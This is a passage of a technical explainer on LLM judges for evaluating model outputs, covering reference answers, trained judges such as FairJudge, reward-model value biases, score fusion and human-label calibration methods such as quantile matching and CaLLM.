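| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
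| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that ignored the reference would score 0% in the second column, because it would pass the old answer and fail the new one. A judge that passed only answers consistent with both the reference and its own knowledge would fail both answers and score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to 50%, and Lee and colleagues did find that the judges' most common error was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. When the researchers chose a wrong reference that matched the judge's own beliefs, the problem almost disappeared.

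Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when the prompt contained the correct answer, and it suggests that newer models may do so even more, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. Lee and colleagues' results are better evidence because they tested GPT-5 directly as a judge.

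On SciQ, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Reasoning did help when the wrong reference was plausible.

It isn't clear that a judge should follow a false reference, such as one claiming that someone with no connection to football was a great goalkeeper. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges recognise a wrong reference and still mark the answer correctly, which would have been useful when 15 of 40 references were faulty. Ignoring the reference is harmful when the reference is correct and the judge's own belief is outdated. The results here are somewhat reassuring, because judges followed the reference more faithfully on questions about fast-changing facts. A developer could also ask the judge for separate verdicts on whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks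 right, and send conflicts to a person.

### When several answers are good

A reference can make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, used official answers as references. It reports that the judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. That 10.8% made up 15% of all the answers people considered correct, and the judge rejected some of them because they were accurate but less specific than the official answer. A model that writes briefly would lose more from this strictness than one that covers everything.

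The problem is worse when there is no single right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find faulty sentences in news summaries. They varied whether the judge also saw the article, a good summary written by a person, or both. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's success rates on faulty and correct sentences.

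| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary did not help the judge on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two people can summarise the same story accurately and choose different facts. If the reference leaves out a fact, the judge may treat a true sentence about it as unsupported, even when the article confirms it. On short questions with one correct answer, the same researchers found that the reference answer helped most. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Each result comes from one dataset, but repeated runs gave nearly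 the same figures, and the difference between the two tasks makes sense.

For summaries and other text based on documents, the source helps a judge more than a reference answer does. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a chatbot answered that its documents didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the documents, it found that they did give a price range. Using a stronger judge didn't make up for a missing source. On a set of 1,100 factual claims, the best of three judges without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst with it had 0.775.

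The instructions should also specify how the judge should use the reference, and the choice of method depends on whether omissions should count against an answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared several methods on questions with more than one part. When the judge broke the answer into separate claims and checked each against the reference, it often passed incomplete answers because everything they contained was true. GPT-4.1 was right in 56.5% of cases with this method, 72.0% with a general rubric and 93.3% when it broke up the reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part. But Zhang had made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the expected content, which is almost exactly the kind of flaw the last method checks for. On 60 cases that Zhang labelled by hand, with a looser standard of completeness,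 checking the answer's claims did better than the general rubric.

A reference can still help set the scale for essays and stories, even though no source settles what the right answer is. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating single responses without a reference gave scores clustered near the top, because most responses look good in isolation. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives its judges a model solution with each essay. It also has them grade three control texts for each case: the model solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. If a judge gives the last two about the same marks as real essays, its scores can't be measuring legal analysis. High marks for the model solution are weaker evidence, because it matches the reference word for word. The controls also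 don't test whether the judge would recognise a good essay that argues the case another way.

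## Do trained judges and small scoring models make verdicts fairer?

Even with a reference answer, the judge may prefer long answers, familiar prose or mainstream English. Developers can try to change these preferences by training the judge on example verdicts, or they can leave the judge as it is and use smaller scoring models alongside it. Both approaches usually depend on earlier verdicts from people or other models, and those verdicts may contain the same biases.

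### How a judge learns from examples

To train a judge, developers start with an open language model and collect questions, answers and verdicts. Each example has a prompt x, with the question and the answers, and a target output y, with the verdict and often an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable, by minimising

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

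where yₜ is the t-th token of the target. If the model gives the correct verdict token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

Developers can also train a judge to ignore the order of the answers by showing it each pair in both orders, with the same answer marked as better. A judge that relies on position will then be wrong half the time, so training discourages that reliance. Developers can also drop the reference answer from some examples so that the judge learns to work both with and without one.

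Swapping the order of the answers works because the right label for the swapped pair is known in advance. A bias in the labels themselves is much harder to remove. Suppose a teacher model wrongly picks the longer answer in 15 of 100 pairs and is right about the other 85. A judge that copies the teacher perfectly will make the same 15 mistakes, but it will score 100% on a test that the same teacher labelled.

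### Good at home, weaker elsewhere

Many early trained judges learned from other models. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) report in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts, JudgeLM and Prometheus on GPT-4's, and Auto-J on people's. The judges' developers reported results close to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but mostly on test sets built like the training data. Huang and colleagues tried each judge on the others' test sets and on LLMBar, the set of answer pairs in which a polished answer may fail to follow the instruction.

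| Judge | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) | LLMBar, ordinary pairs | LLMBar, similar-instruction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 62.0% | 23.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 16.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 93.5% | 64.2% |

The trained judges come fairly close to GPT-4 on the first two tests but fall far behind it on LLMBar. On the similar-instruction pairs, they usually choose the polished answer to the wrong question, which makes them worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues showed that training on misleading answers of the same kind can correct this fault, but it won't necessarily correct others.

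Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and when it had to choose between two, it was right only 24.6% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54.2%. On Prometheus's own test, its scores correlated with GPT-4's labels at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for a later version of GPT-4. This shows that Prometheus closely matches the version of GPT-4 that labelled its data, but not that it is a better judge.

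Huang and colleagues argue that training turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that no longer follows general instructions. When they asked the trained judge Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, it was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% with its ordinary prompt, so the specific instruction apparently had no effect. They also trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth the size of JudgeLM, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, only about a point below JudgeLM.

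Some of their evidence is less clear. They say GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve a lot with better prompts while trained judges don't, but their table shows that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%. The trained judges were also small models from 2023, so the result might be due more to those models than to training.

One proposed compromise is to let the trained judge decide the half of the cases where it is most confident and send the rest to GPT-4. Confidence here is how concentrated the judge's token probabilities are, minus the same measure for the model it was trained from. With JudgeLM as the first judge, this raised accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 75.1%, almost as high as with GPT-4 alone, at about half the cost. Like the earlier method of sending doubtful cases to people, it can't catch mistakes the judge makes with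 high confidence.

### FairJudge: training against bias

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set out to train a judge that avoids these faults. They started with 100,000 of JudgeLM's records, sorted them by subject, difficulty and winner, and removed the comparisons in which both answers were bad. They then drew a balanced sample of about 7,900, raising the share of hard cases from 6% to 17%. They rewrote each record to include a rubric and written reasoning as well as the verdict, and built the FairJudge-16K training set from the results. They trained the judge in three stages from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts text and images.

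The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to apply the rubric it receives. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of judgements on the same case. One judgement follows the rubric, while the other shows the influence of something irrelevant, such as order, length or formatting. The loss is

L = −log σ( β × [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)] ), where h(y) = log π(y | q) − log π_ref(y | q)

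Here q is the case, y⁺ is the preferred judgement and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly differences between π and π_ref count. The loss falls when π gives y⁺ a higher probability relative to y⁻ than π_ref does. The preferred judgements come from a stronger teacher model, so any bias in the teacher can pass to FairJudge here too.

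In the third stage, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model judges the same case several times and each judgement receives a reward. Training then favours the judgements with above-average rewards. If three of four judgements earn 2 points and one earns 0, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the three count as +0.58 each and the other as −1.73.

This stage is meant to stop the judge from contradicting itself, for example by scoring A above B separately and then preferring B in a direct comparison. The main text describes a reward for verdicts that agree across the two formats. But the formula in the appendix rewards outputs for matching scores stored in the training data, and doesn't compare them with the judge's own verdict in the other format. It therefore makes the judge more consistent only as a side effect.

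The table shows agreement with the labels on three tests, after removing each stage in turn.

| Version | PandaLM's test (human labels) | JudgeLM's test | FairJudge's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

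The first column is the most informative, because the other two tests come from the same JudgeLM project as the training data. A gain of seven points on human labels is large for such a small model. It is less certain how much each stage contributes, because the paper lists the untrained model twice, with results up to 2.4 points apart, which is about as much as a whole stage seems to add.

The FairJudge paper doesn't show that its judge is less biased, because it gives no figures for position, length or formatting bias before and after training. Removing the DPO stage, which targets these biases, lowers agreement by 1.1 to 3.4 points, but better agreement doesn't prove that a judge is less biased. The paper's only direct measure of consistency is how often separate scores and direct comparisons lead to the same verdict. This rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two methods still conflict in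 about a third of cases.

FairJudge partly answers the objection that trained judges fail on data unlike their training data. On RewardBench, whose answer pairs come from other sources, it agreed with the labels 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the untrained model, 53.0% for PandaLM-7B and 46.6% for JudgeLM-7B. On ten sets of image tasks with human labels, FairJudge's average accuracy was 69.5%, up from 67.2%, even though JudgeLM's records are text. Its accuracy fell on three of the ten, by about three points each. Training no longer seems to destroy a judge's general ability, but most of the benefit is still limited to data similar to the training data.

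### New models and new questions

A judge may also face unfamiliar material because time passes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to compare solutions to olympiad-style maths problems. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model. Some judges trained on solutions from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on solutions from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

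Every judge trained on the weaker models' solutions was less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, and nearly all the judges trained on strong solutions were less accurate on weak ones. The first result could be explained by strong models' mistakes being harder to spot, but the second could not, so familiarity with the kind of solution must matter as well.

Training judges on the newer solutions raised their accuracy on those solutions by up to 7.6 points and lowered it little or not at all on the older ones. For two of the three models, continuing to train an old judge on new solutions worked almost as well as training a new one from scratch. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the solutions came from the same models as the training solutions.

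This can make a comparison between models unfair, because the judge's errors affect older and newer ones unequally. Singh and colleagues used two sets of questions with checkable answers, so the size of the effect on essays or advice is unknown. A team that uses a trained judge should still retest it whenever it adds a new model.

### Reward models

The reward models that penalised text converted to African American Language are also trained judges, but their only output is a number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a question x. Developers usually train them on people's choices between two answers, using the Bradley–Terry model:

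P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

The loss is −log of this probability for the answer the person chose. If the two bread answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the model gives the first a σ(1) = 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, as in direct scoring, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. But it gives no reasons for its scores, so we can detect a preference for length or a dialect only by comparing its scores on matched texts.

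A reward model's preferences come from its base model as well as its labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built from either Llama or Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

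To trace the cause, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. Training on 77,000 human preferences narrowed the gap between them, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and even then a Qwen-based model still differed from the Llama and Gemma models. The original language models showed the same leanings before any reward training.

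Giving one-word answers about values is very different from judging the quality of an essay, and the evidence on longer answers is only preliminary. But trained judges start from the same base models, so clean labels may not be enough to make them neutral. Christian and colleagues also note that, in practice, choosing a base model means choosing some of its values.

### Giving the judge other models' scores

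Small scoring models can instead supply evidence to an ordinary prompted judge. *Fusion-Eval* (Shu, Wichers and colleagues, 2023) tests this on news summaries and dialogue. For summaries, it uses three scorers. One performs natural language inference (NLI), estimating the probability that the article entails the summary. BLEURT is trained to predict human ratings, and SumBLEURT is a version tuned for summaries. A separate LLM call writes a plan for which scorer to consult on each criterion. The judge receives the plan, the text and the scorers' results, then gives its own scores, which the researchers average over eight runs.

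Suppose an article says the council will close Mill Lane bridge to lorries for 14 days from 3 June, but cars and buses can still cross. Summary A says, "Lorries can't cross Mill Lane bridge for two weeks from 3 June." Summary B says, "Drivers face a fortnight of detours from 3 June, when the council shuts Mill Lane bridge to all traffic." Without help, the judge misses the mistake in B and picks it for its livelier style. The NLI scorer gives A an entailment probability of 0.94 and B 0.03. With these numbers in its prompt, the judge compares B with the article again and cuts B's consistency score from 5 to 1.

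| | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Summary B, judge alone | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Summary B, with the scorer | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 |

The scorer can also be wrong. If a third summary correctly says that lorries can return on 17 June, a scorer that can't add 14 days to a date may give it 0.20. A judge that works out the date itself would ignore the score, but one that relies too heavily on the scorer would penalise a true statement.

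In the actual experiment, adding the scores made the judge agree more closely with people. The figures for summaries are Kendall correlations between system rankings, and those for dialogue are Spearman correlations between ratings of single replies. For dialogue, the added scores were BLEURT and the probability that Google's PaLM 2 assigns to the reply.

| Method | Summaries: factual consistency | Summaries: overall | Dialogue: overall |
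|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 alone | 0.600 | 0.879 | 0.660 |
| Average of the small scorers | 0.550 | 0.828 | 0.697 |
| Average of PaLM 2 and the scorers | 0.583 | 0.895 | 0.737 |
| Fusion-Eval with PaLM 2 | 0.767 | 0.962 | 0.764 |
| Fusion-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.762 | 0.946 | 0.774 |

The improvement on summaries, from a Kendall correlation of 0.879 to 0.962, means that only about five more pairs of systems were in the right order. The test ranks 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers the correlation by about 0.017. On factual consistency, BLEURT alone reached 0.767, so the combined judge only matched its best scorer. On dialogue, a simple average of the scores gave about three-quarters of the gain.

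Whether these scores make the judge fairer depends on the models that produce them. An NLI scorer has a narrow task, and there is no obvious reason it would favour headings or a particular company's models. But BLEURT was trained on human ratings and can pass on the raters' preferences. The probability PaLM 2 assigns to a text is even riskier to use, because it measures how familiar the text is to PaLM 2, and familiarity is one of the proposed causes of self-preference. Fusion-Eval presents this probability to the judge as a sign of natural writing. The overall scores from its GPT-4 version had a correlation of 0.80 with the probability, so GPT-4's verdicts may partly favour text that is familiar to PaLM 2.

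### Choosing the scores with a few human labels

Fusion-Eval leaves it to the judge to decide how much each score matters. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, estimate this from human ratings instead, and need only about 80 of them:

1. An LLM proposes criteria for the task and writes judging prompts for them. By default it produces 17 such metrics.
2. A search tool and an LLM pick the 30 most relevant metrics from these and a library of 48 existing ones.
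3. A regression finds which metrics best predict the human ratings and keeps five.
4. The program reports the five metrics and their weights.

The regression is a form of partial least squares, which can handle many overlapping metrics and few ratings. It finds the weights w that maximise cov(Xw, y)², where X holds the standardised metric scores, y holds the human ratings, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. In the simplest case, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If accuracy, clarity and length have correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with the ratings, their weights are 0.71, 0.57 and 0.42. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than average then gains 0.42 points, whether or not the extra words are useful.

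If people rated padded text higher, AutoMetrics will too. Its advantage over a trained judge is that a developer can see the weight on length and remove it.

The table compares AutoMetrics with a plain LLM judge by their Kendall correlations with human feedback.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini: judge | GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B: judge | Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
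| Code suggestions | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though several of the gains are small. The paper's headline improvement of 33.4% doesn't follow from these figures. It may be a misreading of 0.334, the correlation for product descriptions with GPT-4o-mini. The failure on travel plans shows the danger of small samples, because with only 37 training examples a metric can match the ratings by luck. Ryan and colleagues advise having an expert look for such metrics. They also found that metrics built with one model work less well when another model runs them, so changing the judge means repeating the whole process.

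### A second model that questions the verdict

Some judges can't be retrained because their developers don't release the weights. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, therefore trained a separate model to detect biased verdicts. The detector receives the question, the answers, the judge's verdict and the judge's name. It writes an analysis and then classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If the verdict is classified as biased, the judge receives the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector accepts the verdict or a limit is reached.

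To create training data, the researchers made two versions of each comparison, one ordinary and one misleading. The misleading version cut a correct answer to a bare number, swapped the order of the answers, falsely claimed that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, or gave the correct option a gloomy tone. They called a verdict biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the misleading one. A reasoning model then explained each case, and the researchers kept the 1,670 explanations that reached the correct conclusion.

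The table compares Llama 3.1 70B as a judge with two trained judges, Prometheus 2 and a Skywork model built on the same Llama. The order row gives the share of pairs each judge got right in both orders, and the other rows give accuracy on the misleading versions.

| Bias | Llama alone | Llama with a warning | Llama with the detector | Prometheus 2 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 57.6% | 94.0% | 22.6% | 59.2% |
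| Order | 53.4% | 55.8% | 61.4% | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| False majority | 65.6% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 1.4% | 66.4% |
| Tone | 86.1% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 36.2% | 61.4% |

Training evidently didn't protect either judge against bias in general. Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus, almost never chose the better answer when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the other one. Skywork's training made it more consistent than plain Llama when the order of the answers changed, but much less accurate when the tone changed. The tone questions had three or four options instead of two, and this unfamiliar format may partly explain the lower accuracy, as in the earlier tests of trained judges.

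The detector's large gain on length needs some caution, because the short answer was always correct in the misleading versions of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker judge, improved from 20.2% to 92.0% on these versions with the detector, but it was right on both versions of a question only 44.0% of the time. On nearly half the questions, then, it chose the correct answer when this was a bare number but not when it included the working. A judge that had checked the maths would be unlikely to do that, so the detector was probably steering it towards the shorter answer. Stronger judges show much less of this. GPT-4o was right on 91.2% of the misleading versions and on both versions 86.6% of the time. The detector also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%, even though it was trained for length only on maths problems.

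In the test of order bias, the detector made verdicts more consistent but hardly changed how often they were right. Showing a judge both orders has the same effect. Part of the problem is that the correct answers in this test and the false-majority test came from Chatbot Arena votes, so a detector trained on them learns to call a verdict biased when it differs from what voters liked.

The detector has biases too. In an example from Yang, Bao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini compares two explanations of the difference between the thymus and the thyroid, and picks the shorter one after reading that 90% of people prefer it. The detector labels the verdict biased because the other answer is more detailed and smaller models may lean on majority opinion. GPT-4o-mini then switches to the longer answer. The voter had also chosen that answer, but the detector's objection was based on the amount of detail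 and the judge's reputation.

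## How can a sample of human ratings correct a judge?

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be rewarding length, or the longer answers may really be better, and its verdicts alone can't show which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that any method that separates the two without trusted labels relies on an assumption about how much each contributes. One option is to control how the answers look, as Soumik did by presenting the same content in two styles. Another is to collect a few human labels, which can test the assumption for a particular judge, task and bias. Among 15 judges, the study found a strong verbosity bias in cheap models and none in frontier ones, so a length correction that helps a cheap judge could make a frontier judge worse.

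A judge's average is easier to correct than its individual verdicts, because users can estimate the judge's overall error from a sample of human ratings without finding out which verdicts are wrong. An average is enough for someone who wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, but a teacher who marks essays with a judge's help needs each verdict to be right.

### Moving scores onto the human scale

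A judge that is merely too generous is the easiest to correct. People score a sample of the texts, and a regression finds the straight line that best predicts their scores from the judge's:

predicted human score = a + b × judge's score

If a is −1 and b is 0.9, a judge's 8 becomes 6.2. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) also feed the judge's written evaluation into the regression. A judge may describe a serious error and still give 4 out of 5, and the regression can learn to lower such scores. In a 2026 version of the paper, Sahoo and colleagues say that LLMs describe quality well but often struggle to predict the number a person would give. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* instead models the gap between the judge and people as a weighted sum of features, which could include the answer's length. The weights indicate where the judge and people differ.

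A straight line can't correct a judge that is generous only at the bottom of the scale. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use quantile matching, a classical method from educational testing:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹( F_J(j) )

F_J(j) is the share of labelled texts that the judge scored j or lower. F_H is the same share for human scores, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score at the same point in the distribution. Suppose the judge gives 20% of the texts a 3, 30% a 4 and 50% a 5, while people give 20% a 1, 30% a 3 and 50% a 4. The judge's 3 and the human 1 both cover the lowest 20% of scores, so the judge's 3 becomes a 1. Its 4 becomes a 3, and its 5 becomes a 4.

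Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods on five datasets with five-point scales. Quantile matching reduced the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches with human scores from about 42% to 55%. Several other methods did nearly as well on these two measures. Quantile matching had a clearer lead in reproducing the spread of human scores, which it is designed to do.

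Correction also brought some cheap judges close to expensive ones. Averaged across methods, gpt-oss-20b's error came within 0.02 points of GPT-5's. But the gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-2b grew from 0.08 to 0.20, perhaps partly because up to 20% of the small model's outputs were unreadable. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric, because a single mapping can't correct a judge that is too strict on one rubric and too lenient on another.

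These corrections don't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after correction. A mapping that never decreases can't put a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one, so if the judge gives the wrong bread answer 8 and the right one 6, correction can't rank the right one higher. Quantile matching ignores which text received which score, so a judge that assigned scores at random, in the right proportions, would match the human distribution perfectly.

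A correction needs more information than one score for each answer if it is to change the order of the answers. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes *RULERS*, a system that gets this information from a checklist. An LLM turns the rubric into a fixed list of items, and the judge marks each one absent, partly present or clearly present, citing evidence from the text. A regression uses human scores to weight each group of items, and quantile matching then converts the result to the human scale.

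On student essays, *RULERS* raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores to 0.71, from 0.44 when the model was asked for a single score. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.20 to 0.68. These figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The comparison favours *RULERS* because the other methods used no human labels, but further tests in the paper suggest that the labels alone don't explain the gain. On a set of summaries rated by people, Llama 3.1 8B did worse with *RULERS* (0.21) than with an ordinary checklist (0.26).

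### Using labels to write the rubric

In 2023, many judging prompts gave a scale, such as 0 to 100, without explaining what the numbers meant. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, had GPT-4 work out a rubric from expert scores. Their method, AutoCalibrate, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 sees a few texts with their expert scores and writes a rubric that would explain them. It repeats this many times with different examples.
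2. GPT-4 scores the labelled texts with each rubric, and the program keeps the rubrics whose scores correlate best with the experts' scores.
3. GPT-4 sees texts on which it disagreed strongly with the experts, and revises the rubrics.
4. The program picks the best rubric from the old and new ones.

AutoCalibrate raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.578 to 0.638 on one set of news summaries and from 0.493 to 0.529 on another. For detecting unsupported claims, the correlation rose from 0.643 to 0.703. But the lower figures come from GPT-4 with no rubric, so part of the gain may come from having any rubric. On the second set of summaries, G-Eval, a GPT-4 judge with a rubric that wasn't tuned on human ratings, reached 0.514, only 0.015 below AutoCalibrate.

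The raters' tastes can enter the rubric through revision. In one case, after GPT-4 was shown its mistakes in judging the fluency of news summaries, it added a rule that a summary should use the right format and not be a list of bullet points. The rank correlation between its scores and human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The new rule is a style preference, but a developer can read and delete it, which is much harder to do with a preference in a trained judge's weights.

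### Bias as miscalibration within a group

Good calibration overall can hide a bias towards longer answers. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) deals with this by checking calibration separately within groups of comparisons. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the first answer in each of 200 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Judge's confidence in the first answer | People prefer the first answer |
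|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 100 | 80% | 64% |
| First answer is shorter | 100 | 80% | 96% |
| All | 200 | 80% | 80% |

The last row looks perfect, but the judge is 16 points too confident in longer answers and 16 points not confident enough in shorter ones. The paper defines the bias for a group g as

bias(g) = max over bands I of | E[ Y − f(X) | X is in g, f(X) is in I ] |

X is a comparison of two answers, and f(X) is the judge's confidence that the first is better. Y is 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. E is the average, and each I is a band of confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8. The bands are necessary because a judge might be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and these errors could cancel out in a single average.

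Position bias, verbosity bias and family bias all fit this definition. For family bias, one group contains the comparisons in which only the first answer comes from the judge's own family. Multicalibration, an idea from 2018, requires the error to be small in every group and band at the same time. The new method, CaLLM, applies it to a judge in four steps:

1. The judge compares each pair of answers once and states its confidence.
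2. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The program subtracts one embedding from the other and keeps the 4 to 32 combinations of numbers that vary most. These describe how the two answers differ.
3. On comparisons with human labels, a learning program searches these numbers and the stated confidence for regions where the judge is consistently too confident or not confident enough. It corrects the confidence in each region.
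4. On new comparisons, the program applies the same corrections, and the answer with a corrected confidence above 0.5 wins.

The method doesn't change the judge, so it can also work with commercial models. Nobody has to list the biases in advance, because the program can find a region of long, confident answers without a name for it.

### Why it helps to name a bias

The program can correct only what the embeddings reveal. With one confidence band, and leaving out one further term, the paper proves that

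bias(g) ≤ (α × τ + λ × φ) / p

Here α × τ is the error that the procedure leaves in patterns it can detect. λ is the part of the judge's error that the embeddings don't capture, φ is the part of the group's membership that they don't capture, and p is the group's share of all comparisons. Because λ and φ are multiplied, the program can correct a bias if the embeddings capture either the error or the group. If a developer names the group, by adding a number that marks whether each comparison belongs to it, φ becomes zero and the term left out above disappears.

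Dividing by p makes the guarantee weak for small groups. Suppose a judge always reports a confidence of 0.5 and the embeddings contain no information about dialect. In the 5% of comparisons where only the first answer is in dialect, people prefer it 90% of the time. In the rest, they prefer the first answer 47.9% of the time. The overall average is 50%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated, but it is off by 40 percentage points on the dialect group. The program cannot find this error unless someone records which answers are in dialect.

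### What CaLLM achieved

The main tests use Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. "Position error" in the table measures how far the judge's confidence is from the human verdicts. It is a percentage based on the sum of the gaps across confidence levels, for the position group with the largest error.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Accuracy: judge alone | Accuracy: CaLLM | Position error: CaLLM | Position error: CaLLM with biases named |
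|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety questions) | 73,900 | 63% | 69% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 63% | 68% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| PPE (votes in several languages) | 10,200 | 64% | 67% | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86% | 93% | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79% | 81% | 13.4 | 12.5 |

Compared with the judge alone, CaLLM reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for verbosity and 46% for family. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Naming the biases reduced verbosity error by a further 32% on average, and by about half on the PKU data. It made less difference for family bias, where little error remained. Results were similar with Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge. With embeddings from a separate small model, CaLLM reduced position and family error about as well, but reduced verbosity error less.

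Correcting a bias doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Suppose CaLLM reverses a verdict because the corrected confidence in the other answer is 0.6. If that figure is right, the new verdict is correct 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the old one. Reversing 10% of all verdicts, each at this confidence, would then raise accuracy by 2 percentage points.

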